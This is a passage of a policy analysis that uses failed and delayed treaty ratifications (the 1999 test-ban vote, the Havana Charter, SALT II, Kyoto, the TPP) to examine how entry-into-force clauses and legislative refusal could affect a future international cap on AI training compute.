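Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until the administration had submitted two unrelated agreements, and nothing happened for almost two years. In September 1999 a Democratic senator threatened to hold up other business unless the treaty reached the floor. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, then surprised the Democrats by offering a vote within days.

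They accepted on 1 October, because otherwise there would be no vote until the next Congress. The terms allowed 18 hours of debate and one amendment for each party, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. By comparison, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor.

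Lott knew that he would win before the hearings began on 5 October. Jon Kyl, a Republican senator, had been holding staff strategy meetings since February. When senators returned in September, Lott learned that 34 would vote no, which was enough to block the treaty. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country*, he and Helms still wanted 40 before any debate, because Helms expected some to give way under White House pressure, as some had over chemical weapons in 1997. By the end of the month Kyl had 42, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks.

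Opponents gave two main reasons for voting no. The first was that the treaty bans explosions of any size, but no verification network can detect the smallest. General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and other witnesses for the administration conceded this but said that tests too small to detect would have no military importance. Richard Lugar, a Republican whom other senators respected on arms control, was not persuaded. He called the verification regime "ineffective" and the enforcement process "practically nonexistent", according to International Information Programs, a US government news service.

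The second was the reliability of American weapons. Without test explosions, the United States would have to use computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check that its ageing warheads still worked. This programme cost $4.5 billion a year, and James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, told senators that it would not be fully running for another ten years. He particularly objected to a permanent ban.

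The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories were more cautious than the White House wanted. They spoke of "uncharted waters" and said they could not guarantee success. When a Democratic senator pressed them, they supported the treaty on condition that Congress fully funded the programme and adopted six safeguards. Under one safeguard, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify a critical type of weapon.

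Many senators also complained about the schedule. In *Lugar Opposes Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Lugar (1999) regretted that the Senate was taking up the treaty in an "abrupt and truncated manner", though he also opposed it on other grounds. Sixty-two senators signed a letter on 12 October asking for a delay, including 24 Republicans according to Bunn's *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End*. But changing the schedule required the agreement of all 100 senators, and a small group who wanted to defeat the treaty refused. Clinton would not promise to keep the treaty off the floor for the rest of his term.

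Opponents of delay also had a legal argument. According to an article that one of them placed in the Congressional Record (1999), a postponed treaty would still bind the United States because a signatory has a duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose. These opponents wanted a vote to remove that constraint.

The treaty lost on 13 October by 48 votes to 51, with one senator answering "present", as the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) shows. It fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Only four Republicans voted for it, and no Democrat voted against it.

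Within hours Clinton said that the United States would keep to the testing moratorium it had observed since 1992. Most of the treaty's opponents agreed with him, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). A president can end a moratorium at any time, so their agreement suggests that they saw no urgent need to test American weapons and mainly disliked permanently giving up the option. The withdrawal safeguard was meant to answer that worry, but publicly leaving a treaty is a bigger step than ending a voluntary pause.

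### Two scientific reviews that came after the vote

The US National Academy of Sciences examined both objections in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Its panel, which included former weapons scientists, concluded that the United States could keep confidence in its existing weapons without testing, provided it paid for the necessary work. The main way to cheat on a test ban is to set off the bomb in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. The panel judged that, with a complete monitoring network in place, a country could not be confident of hiding an explosion larger than one or two kilotons this way.

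Ten years later a second panel had much more evidence, because the laboratories had maintained the weapons for two decades without a test and most of the monitoring network was running. In *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the panel reached the same conclusion about the American arsenal, again on condition of steady funding. It also found that the network could detect explosions well below one kiloton in most places. Countries might still hide smaller explosions, but the panel thought these would not let Russia or China develop weapons very different from those they had already tested.

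Neither review led to a vote on ratification, even though they addressed the objections that senators had raised. President George W. Bush opposed ratification when the first appeared. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue it "immediately and aggressively", but he never found 67 senators to support it and did not ask for a vote. President Trump's first administration announced in 2018 that it would not seek ratification. The reviews did not change that outcome, though they may have helped sustain the moratorium and the laboratories' budgets. That would be hard to prove either way.

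### The 44-state rule

American ratification alone would not have brought the treaty into force. An annex lists 44 states that took part in the final stage of the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. All 44 must ratify, and the treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them does. The negotiators wanted to bind every country that might be able to build a bomb, but this requirement lets any one of them keep the treaty from taking effect.

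Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. Its stated reason was to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In total, 179 states have ratified, most recently Tonga, but ratifications by other states cannot replace any of the nine.

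The Senate's refusal in 1999 was enough on its own to keep the treaty from entering into force. If the Senate had voted yes, China might well have followed, and Russia would have lost its excuse for leaving. But India, Pakistan and North Korea had their own reasons to stay out, and would still have blocked the treaty.

#### What works without the treaty in force

The signatories have built the monitoring system anyway, through a preparatory commission in Vienna. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant in 2026 that more than 90 per cent of the planned 337 stations and laboratories were ready. They can detect a 500-tonne explosion anywhere in the world, half the size of the smallest explosion the designers had aimed to detect. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. Russia has 32 of the facilities and still sends their data to Vienna, three years after revoking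 its ratification.

But nobody can order an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, although about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed one in Namibia in 2026. Floyd said the network would never detect explosions with yields close to zero, and that confidence about those has to come from other sources, including inspections. Senators who objected in 1999 that the treaty was too hard to verify therefore helped keep its strongest means of verification out of use.

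#### The dispute over small tests in 2025 and 2026

The missing inspections became important when the United States accused other countries of secret testing. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests warheads, so it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify which he meant.

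Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China denies it, and the seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In March a State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the alleged Russian and Chinese tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). He also said the administration had not decided what any test programme would look like.

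The United States has meanwhile been trying to get better at detecting muffled nuclear tests. It set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate one, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

Russia says that it will test only if others do first. On 15 November 2026 its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, promised proportionate countermeasures in that case and said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026). Still, there have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. Most of what the test-ban treaty was meant to achieve has happened even though it never took effect, but the end of the Cold War and the cost of testing also deserve some of the credit.

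### The Havana Charter: a treaty nobody voted on

After the Second World War, the United States proposed an International Trade Organization alongside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Officials worked on its charter at conferences in London, New York and Geneva before 53 countries signed the final text in Havana in March 1948. The charter covered tariffs, commodity agreements, cartels, investment and employment, with detailed exceptions for countries that had been reluctant to agree.

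President Truman submitted the charter to Congress in April 1949 as a joint resolution rather than a treaty. A House committee held hearings a year later, but neither chamber voted on it. In December 1950 the administration announced that it would not ask Congress again to approve the charter. Other governments, which had been waiting for the United States, gave up too.

Opposition from American business was a major reason the United States did not ratify the charter. William Diebold, in *The End of the I.T.O.* (1952), described an alliance between protectionists, who thought the charter opened the American market too far, and "perfectionists", who thought its many exceptions let other countries keep theirs closed. Further drafting could not have satisfied both groups. Removing an exception to please the perfectionists would have lost the support of the government that had demanded it, and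 the protectionists would have liked the result even less. Congress also had more urgent matters, including the Marshall Plan, NATO and, from June 1950, the Korean War.

The charter failed even though the two-thirds rule did not apply to it and Truman's Democrats controlled both houses when he submitted it. A hostile opposition party therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The tariff part survived because it did not depend on the rest. Twenty-three countries had already negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and Truman brought the United States into it provisionally in 1948 under authority Congress had given him to cut tariffs. It governed most world trade until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

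### SALT II: a treaty overtaken by events

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, which Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, took almost seven years to negotiate. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250, and was to last until the end of 1985. The text defined each type of weapon in detail and specified how to count missiles that carried several warheads.

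The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held long hearings and approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 in November 1979. In late December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter, who did not want to lose the vote, asked the Senate to put off its debate, and it never voted. Few senators now wanted to approve an agreement with the Soviet Union, even though the invasion had not changed the treaty's numbers or made launchers harder to count.

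The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan may have ended a campaign for ratification that was already failing. Opponents had argued throughout 1979 that SALT II left the Soviet Union with an advantage in the largest missiles, and a dispute over Soviet soldiers in Cuba had delayed the Senate debate that autumn. Nobody can know whether Carter would have won the 67 votes he needed without the invasion.

Each government said it would not undercut the treaty as long as the other didn't. President Reagan continued this policy even though he had called the treaty "fatally flawed" as a candidate. Both sides mostly kept to the central limits on missiles with several warheads, but the Soviet Union did not dismantle the roughly 250 older weapons that ratification would have obliged it to give up. The United States also accused the Soviet Union of building a new missile that the treaty prohibited. In May 1986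 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer keep to the limits, and in November it exceeded them.

SALT II did better than the Havana Charter after ratification failed because each side could keep counting launchers with satellites and other national means, without a new organisation. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot count the operations performed inside it, so an unratified limit on training with no inspectors would depend much more on trust.

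### Does settling the technical terms first make ratification safer?

Years of expert work before a government signs a treaty should reduce the risk that legislators later refuse to ratify it, provided that they object mainly on technical grounds, that experts can answer their objections, and that the answers stay accepted until the vote. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the legislature may still reject the treaty even if the experts do their work well.

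#### Are the objections mainly technical?

In the dispute over the Havana Charter, companies and their allies in Congress disagreed about who would gain from trade, not about technical questions. Objections to SALT II were partly technical until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, after which Soviet conduct mattered more than anything in the treaty's text.

The test ban is harder to classify. Its opponents talked mostly about verification and reliability, and Lott insisted that they had judged the treaty on its merits. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* rejects that account and describes the debate and vote as highly partisan. Fifty Republicans and no Democrats voted against the treaty, which suggests that party mattered a great deal but does not show that the technical reasons were insincere. Republicans tended to trust different advisers and began with more doubt about whether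 arms control worked at all.

#### Can experts answer them?

Experts could estimate the smallest explosion the test ban's monitoring network would detect and what the laboratories would need to maintain a warhead, but they could not say how much undetected testing the United States should tolerate. One supporter called this a "balance of risks" in a floor speech in GovInfo's collection and asked whether the country would be better off with the treaty or without it. Schlesinger had much the same facts as the laboratory directors but weighed them differently.

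Opponents of ratification can also find experts. The White House had the support of 32 Nobel laureates in physics, but Kyl sent former defense secretaries and former laboratory staff to talk privately with undecided Republicans over the summer, which was probably more effective than a public letter.

The test ban also made some doubt about compliance unavoidable, because it prohibits explosions of any size but its monitoring network can detect only those above a certain size. A low training threshold would leave a similar gap, because small clusters are easy to hide, and negotiators could narrow that gap only by allowing larger training runs.

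#### Do the answers last until the vote?

SALT II shows how quickly a plan for monitoring a treaty can become outdated. The United States had been recording Soviet missile tests from listening posts in northern Iran, but it lost the posts in the revolution of early 1979, a few months before Carter signed the treaty. His officials had to explain to the Senate how they would monitor Soviet compliance without them.

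Most of the evidence that emerged after the 1999 vote on the test ban favoured ratification. The monitoring network and the weapons programme both performed better than the sceptics had feared. The accusation against China has since reopened the question of very small tests, which the experts had always said monitoring could not cover.

The problem would be much worse for AI. Three years passed between Clinton's signature and the Senate's vote. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, developers would get 27 times as much out of the same computation after that long. A committee that judged 10^24 operations a safe limit at signature would have to redo its work before the vote, and opponents could fairly ask why its new figure would last any longer.

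These three cases are all failures, so they cannot show how much technical preparation helps. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 after long technical negotiations that included the chemical industry. Bunn points out that the treaty had another advantage, since Republican presidents had negotiated and signed it. Of the 44 named states, 35 have ratified the test ban, and some of them might have hesitated without a credible monitoring system.

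Bunn also estimates that only a dozen or so Senate Republicans opposed arms limits on principle. If he is right, most of the 51 who voted no might have accepted a treaty after a longer and calmer debate. That would support the technical approach, but the estimate is untested because no president since has risked a second vote.

The scientists' work was clearly useful for the monitoring system, which governments could build without waiting for the Senate to ratify. Similar work on AI verification would be worthwhile even if it did little for ratification, because governments that are unsure about a limit could at least learn what the others are training.

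### Refusal as the legislature's job

The discussion so far has treated refusal as a risk to reduce, but the opposite view is that a legislature that rejects a treaty is doing its constitutional duty. An opponent of the test ban argued in the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the Senate rejected the treaty because it was a bad one. The writer noted that six former defense secretaries had opposed it and denied that anybody had appealed to party loyalty.

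There are good reasons to let legislators reject a treaty that experts support. Negotiators who have spent years on a text want it to succeed, and so do the experts who helped them. A permanent treaty also binds later governments and voters who had no part in it. Somebody outside the negotiation should be able to say no, and that power would be worthless if legislators could use it only when experts agreed with them. By this reasoning, Congress could reasonably refuse a cap on AI training that it thought China could evade, even if inspectors were confident that China could not.

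The argument is weaker as a defence of what happened in 1999. Clinton complained that many Republicans had committed themselves before hearing any witnesses, and the opponents' own count supports him, at least for public hearings. Private briefings from Schlesinger and others may have informed them well. But a majority of senators said in writing that they would rather wait, and the rules let a few colleagues overrule them. In the Havana case, it is hard to credit Congress with exercising judgment because it never reached one. SALT II comes closest to the ideal, since the hearings lasted months and the president withdrew his request when circumstances changed.

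### How a threat of refusal can help a negotiator

The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) gave the standard account of how ratification affects bargaining. It describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators from different countries try to agree on a text at the first level, and each has to get it approved at home at the second. A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would win approval at home. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

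A smaller win-set can still get a country a better deal. Suppose China would accept any training cap between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, and the American president would accept any between 10^24 and 10^26. They can agree on any cap from 10^24 to 10^25. China prefers the lower end, which would hold back the leading country, and the United States prefers the higher end.

Suppose the Senate would reject anything below 5 × 10^24. The president can truthfully tell Beijing that a lower figure would fail, which leaves only the range from 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 to bargain over. The Senate has moved the result towards what Washington wanted without the president having to refuse anything. But if the Senate insisted on more than 10^25, the win-sets would no longer overlap and there would be no agreement.

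Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government goes back on its word because it sees an advantage, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep its word but cannot get the agreement ratified. Clinton's failure in 1999 and Truman's were both involuntary. Other governments lose the agreement in either case, and they may find it hard to tell which kind of defection they are facing, since a negotiator can always exaggerate how difficult the legislature is.

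A threat to refuse ratification is useful while the text is still being negotiated, because the other side can adjust its terms. Once experts and diplomats have settled every detail, a new demand from the Senate forces negotiators to reopen the text or lose the treaty. The American senators who opposed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty did not get a better one, because more than 150 countries had already signed the existing text by 1999.

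The threat also works only if the other side can tell what would satisfy the legislature. In September 1999 even the White House did not know that Kyl already had the votes to defeat the treaty. Chinese negotiators would have even less information about what limit on AI training the Senate would accept.

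## When one refusal stops the agreement for everyone

The US Senate has approved neither the nuclear test-ban treaty nor the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The test-ban treaty can take effect only if 44 named states, including the United States, ratify it, and it is still not in force. The convention required ratification by any 60 states, took effect in 1994 and now has about 170 parties. The entry-into-force clause thus determines whether a state's refusal keeps only that state out or prevents the agreement from taking effect at all.

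Negotiators use four kinds of formula to set when an agreement takes effect. A clause may require a certain number of states to ratify, which gives nobody a veto as long as enough others are willing. It may name states that must ratify, which gives each of them a veto. It may require ratification by states that together hold a certain share of some quantity, such as emissions or economic output. Or it may combine these conditions, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which required ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and any 40 other states.

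Under a share formula, a state's power to block depends on who else has refused. Suppose that the clause requires T per cent of the total, and that states holding R per cent have already said no. Another state, with a share of s per cent, is then pivotal if

s > 100 − T − R

The right-hand side is the share that can still stay out without stopping the treaty. Every refusal reduces it, so a state can acquire a veto through other states' refusals, without doing anything itself.

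### How the Kyoto Protocol made Russia pivotal

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialised countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions and together cut them to at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. According to the United Nations, the protocol would enter into force 90 days after 55 parties to the UN climate convention had joined, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

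The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent of those emissions and Russia for 17.4 per cent. Neither could block the protocol alone, because it could take effect without states accounting for up to 45 per cent. But each refusal reduced the share that other states could withhold without blocking it.

| States that have refused | Share that can still stay out | Single states with a veto |
|---|---|---|
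| None | 45% | None |
| United States | 8.9% | Russia (17.4%) |
| United States and Australia (2.1%) | 6.8% | Russia, Japan (8.5%), Germany (7.4%) |

The American refusal was predictable. In July 1997, five months before the negotiators finished, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited industrialised countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but in passing it the Senate had announced what Putnam would call its win-set. The negotiators then agreed on a text outside that win-set, since the protocol set no limits for China, India or any other developing country.

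The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 and never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush told four Republican senators that he opposed it because it exempted most of the world's population and would harm the economy. Without the United States, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for 63.9 per cent of the 1990 emissions. Without Russia as well, they accounted for only 46.5 per cent, so the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

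Russia already had a generous deal. It only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed. It could sell the difference to countries that were missing their targets. The American exit made Russia's consent essential, but it also removed the largest likely buyer of Russian allowances.

The other governments were still negotiating the detailed rules, and they made concessions to keep doubtful countries in. At Marrakesh in November 2001, they raised the credit that Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests from about 18 million to 33 million tonnes a year. The European Union and its members ratified in May 2002, and Japan followed on 4 June. The next day, Australia's prime minister announced that his country would not ratify. Japan and Germany had already joined by then, so Russia was the only state that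 could still block the agreement on its own.

Russia took more than two years to decide. President Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that the protocol would hold back Russian growth, and in December 2003 he said Russia could not ratify it in its existing form. Russia also needed the EU's agreement to join the World Trade Organization, and the two sides reached a deal on 21 May 2004. Russia promised to raise the price of gas for its own industry, but by less than the EU had wanted. Putin said that day that the EU had met Russia halfway on trade and that this would help the protocol. The State Duma approved ratification in October by 334 votes to 73, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

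The forest credits are clearer evidence than the trade agreement that Russia gained from its veto, because governments changed the protocol's rules in Russia's favour after they knew they needed it to ratify. Putin publicly linked the trade agreement to ratification, but ratification was not a term of the agreement. Russia might well have ratified anyway, since the protocol required no cuts from it and offered it allowances to sell. Even with the trade agreement, Russia did not join the World Trade Organization until 2012.

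The choice of 1990 as the base year also helped Russia. Its 17.4 per cent share reflected the Soviet-era economy, and by 2004 its actual share of industrialised countries' emissions was smaller. Negotiators wanted fixed figures so that everyone could check whether the protocol had met its condition, but those figures gave Russia more weight than its 2004 emissions would have.

#### Canada's exit

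Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level. In 2009 its emissions were about 17 per cent above that target. Peter Kent, the environment minister in a later Conservative government, announced in December 2011 that Canada would leave, saying that compliance would cost about C$14 billion. The protocol required one year's notice, and the exit took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the period for meeting the target.

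The protocol continued without Canada. It would have continued even if the remaining parties had fallen below 55 per cent, because under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention a drop below the entry-into-force threshold does not by itself end a treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise. An entry-into-force formula therefore protects a state only until the treaty takes effect. A government that joins an AI agreement because the United States and China are both in it cannot rely on the formula to release it when one of them leaves.

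The rule for bringing an agreement into force can also cause delay even when no single state has a veto. In 2012, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol agreed on new emissions targets for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of them. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

For the Paris Agreement of 2015, negotiators kept the thresholds of 55 states and 55 per cent of emissions, but counted emissions from the whole world. The official table gave China 20 per cent and the United States 18 per cent, so the agreement could have entered into force even if neither had joined. It entered into force less than a year after it was adopted.

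### The Trans-Pacific Partnership after the United States left

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in February 2016. It was to take effect 60 days after all twelve had completed their domestic procedures. If they had not done so within two years, six would be enough, provided they had produced at least 85 per cent of the group's economic output in 2013.

The United States produced about 60 per cent of that output and Japan about 18 per cent. The agreement could take effect without countries that together produced up to 15 per cent, so each of these two had a veto. The requirement of six countries hardly mattered, because the other ten together produced little more than a fifth of the total.

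President Trump withdrew the American signature in January 2017, three days after Japan had completed its procedures. No combination of the remaining countries could satisfy the clause. The other eleven wrote a second treaty, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, and signed it in March 2018. It incorporates most of the original text but replaces the article on entry into force with one that required only six ratifications, regardless of the size of the economies. Australia was the sixth to ratify, and the agreement took effect on 30 December 2018.

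The eleven also suspended 22 provisions, half of them on intellectual property, including longer copyright terms and extra protection for new medicines. The United States had wanted these intellectual property provisions, and several other countries had accepted them in return for access to the American market. All the suspended provisions remain in the text, and the parties can restore them by consensus, for example if the United States wanted to return.

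The 85 per cent rule therefore kept the original treaty from taking effect but delayed the remaining countries by less than two years. They could revive it because a tariff cut between Japan and Australia benefits both, even if the United States takes no part. The main benefit of a training limit, by contrast, is that the leading developers stop, and the remaining states could not recover that by rewriting the entry-into-force clause. They could keep only the parts that are useful without the leading developers, such as common rules for counting computation or a trained inspectorate.

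### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires parties to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit training. It will enter into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*.

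The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories as of 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified the convention, at a meeting in Moldova on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include the United States and Britain but not China.

At least three member states must still ratify, and the EU probably counts as one of the five ratifications needed. If so, Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which have all signed, could bring the total to five without any other country. An American refusal would deprive the convention of an important member but could not stop it from taking effect.

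The low threshold suits the convention's obligations, because a government that protects its citizens from unfair automated decisions loses little if another government fails to do the same. The EU has even less reason to wait, since it declared on ratifying that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which they must obey anyway. Yet the threshold was still unmet more than two years after the treaty opened for signature, possibly because governments see no hurry to ratify when nobody has a veto.

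### A share formula for computing capacity

Negotiators of a training limit might copy the Kyoto Protocol and require ratification by states that hold a certain share of the world's AI computing capacity. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, used customs records to estimate in October 2026 where the capacity added since 2022 had ended up. It put 72 per cent in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else.

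If every other state ratifies, these shares give the following results.

| Share of capacity the clause requires | Without the United States | Without China | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18% | Can enter into force | Can enter into force | Can enter into force |
| Over 18%, up to 28% | Can enter into force | Can enter into force | Blocked |
| Over 28%, up to 90% | Blocked | Can enter into force | Blocked |
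| Over 90% | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The United States could block the treaty at any threshold above 28 per cent, but China could do so only above 90 per cent. Kyoto's threshold of 55 per cent would therefore give the United States a veto but not China, and the United States could meet it alone. If the clause also required 55 states to ratify, the United States and 54 small partners could bring the treaty into force without China. Few American senators would accept that result, and China would object to a clause that gave its rival a veto but not itself.

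A threshold high enough to require China's participation also gives vetoes to other states. At 91 per cent, any group of states with more than 9 per cent of capacity, only half of what the rest of the world holds, could block the agreement. If states with 5 per cent had already refused, China would be pivotal at every threshold above 85 per cent.

A threshold of 15 per cent could bring a cap into force without either leading power. Almost all the other countries with large data centres would have to ratify it, and 82 per cent of the world's capacity would remain outside the agreement. The ratifying countries could not stop frontier training, and their own developers might move to the United States or rent chips there.

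#### The shares depend on what negotiators count

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covered 500 large systems and found that about 75 per cent of their combined performance was located in the United States and 15 per cent in China. On those figures, China would have a veto over any agreement that needed ratification by countries holding more than 85 per cent of that performance.

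If capacity is counted by the owner's nationality, China's weight is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned 71 per cent. China's refusal alone could then block the agreement only if the threshold were about 95 per cent or higher. The estimate excludes smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's total on Epoch AI's median estimate. Including them would raise China's share to between 7 and 8 per cent.

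A clause that required 92 per cent would therefore give China a veto if negotiators counted chips by location, but not if they counted them by owner. They would also have to decide whether to count chips by user, because most leading developers train on chips they do not own, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. When a Chinese company rents American-owned chips in Malaysia, three countries have some claim to the capacity. If negotiators counted only the computation used to train frontier models, the United States and China would account for nearly all of it, according to a chart by Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

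The Chinese figures are also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because outsiders can see so little of the country's infrastructure. China could resolve the uncertainty by declaring its chips. A share formula would give it a reason to do so, since hidden chips would not count towards a veto, but the declaration would also show inspectors and rivals where to look.

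Negotiators could fix the shares in an annex, as they did for Kyoto and Paris, but the annex would soon be out of date. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. If total capacity grew at that rate, it would be sixteen times as large after three years, and most of it would have been built after the negotiators wrote the annex.

It is unclear whether China's share will rise or fall. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes it will rise from about 11 per cent, measured by electrical power, to about 15 per cent by 2031. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A fixed table would protect China's weight if its share later fell, much as the 1990 figures protected Russia's.

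Naming the United States and China in the clause would be simpler. Each would have a veto regardless of how many chips it owned, nobody would need to measure capacity first, and a smaller holder could not block the agreement unless the clause named it too.

### What the AI drafts provide

Miotti's draft needs only two ratifications to enter into force, and it would bind each later member 30 days after that state deposited its ratification with the UN Secretary-General. France and Britain alone could bring the treaty into force, but their AI companies would have to stop training at 10^24 operations while American and Chinese competitors carried on.

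MIRI's summary of the agreement by Scher and colleagues lists no article on entry into force, but the text shows that they consider the United States and China indispensable. They give the two countries the first two seats on the Executive Council and argue that a coalition of the two could attract or pressure nearly all other states. In effect, both countries would have to ratify the agreement for it to enter into force.

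A final text should spell out that formula, because the Vienna Convention's default rule otherwise gives every negotiating state a veto. If only the United States and China negotiated, the default would produce the same two vetoes, but with a dozen negotiating states it would produce twelve, some perhaps held by governments with hardly any AI chips. Scher and colleagues sketch a staged plan that begins with measures between the two powers and brings in other countries later, which would avoid the extra vetoes if those countries joined by accession.

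### Protecting early joiners without handing out vetoes

A high threshold for entry into force protects the states that ratify early. Suppose that Britain, France, Japan and South Korea accept a cap but the United States and China do not. Companies in the four countries would give up their largest models, while the risk from American and Chinese models would remain. If the agreement required both the United States and China to ratify before it took effect, the four could ratify early without putting themselves in that position, because the cap would not bind their companies until then. This requirement may also make ratification more attractive, since each government knows that if it limits its companies, the others will limit theirs.

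Naming the states that must ratify gives each of them a veto. A state can trade its ratification for concessions, as Russia did, or withhold it, as several states still do with the test ban. This is a serious objection to a long list of required states. It is much weaker against a list of only the United States and China, because a training limit that lacked either one would fail anyway, whatever the treaty's terms for entry into force. The United States already has a veto in practice, and naming it would only add a legal one.

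That legal obstacle would still prevent inspections among the states willing to accept them, as it has for thirty years under the test ban. A low threshold avoids this, but it may produce a treaty that leaves out the states that matter most. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons reached its required 50 ratifications in 2020 and took effect in January 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

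A low threshold can put pressure on a major power to ratify. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, and the 65th ratified in October 1996, before either the United States or Russia. The treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without them. Non-members would have no say in setting up the inspectorate, and their chemical companies would face trade restrictions. The Senate consented on 24 April, and the United States ratified the next day. The deadline gave it a reason not to delay further, though American industry's existing support for the treaty also helped.

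A small group of countries might be able to put similar pressure on the leaders in AI. The Netherlands owns few AI chips, but ASML's machines are essential for making them, so a coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have more influence than its 18 per cent share of computing capacity suggests. However, these countries depend on the United States for their defence and would hesitate to withhold equipment from it. They could act more easily against China, and to some extent they already do.

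The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, offers a way to avoid setting one threshold for everyone. The 1967 text set conditions for entry into force, including ratification by every state in the region and by outside powers with nuclear weapons or territories there, but let each state waive them for itself. States that did so were bound from 1969 onwards, while Brazil and Chile ratified without a waiver and remained unbound until 1994.

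An AI agreement could copy this by normally taking effect only after the United States and China ratify, while letting any other state waive that condition for itself. Britain could then accept inspections at once, while Japan could ratify but wait for the two powers. A state that waived the condition would risk being undercut, so the arrangement would work best if that state could begin with declarations and inspections and postpone the cap.

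## Reopening terms that had been settled

In April 2025 the members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved rules that would make ships pay for some of their greenhouse gas emissions. They have since postponed the final vote twice, and in December 2026 they agreed to continue from a weaker text. The opponents, led by the United States and Saudi Arabia, reopened the negotiation without any government having refused to ratify the rules or withdrawn from them.

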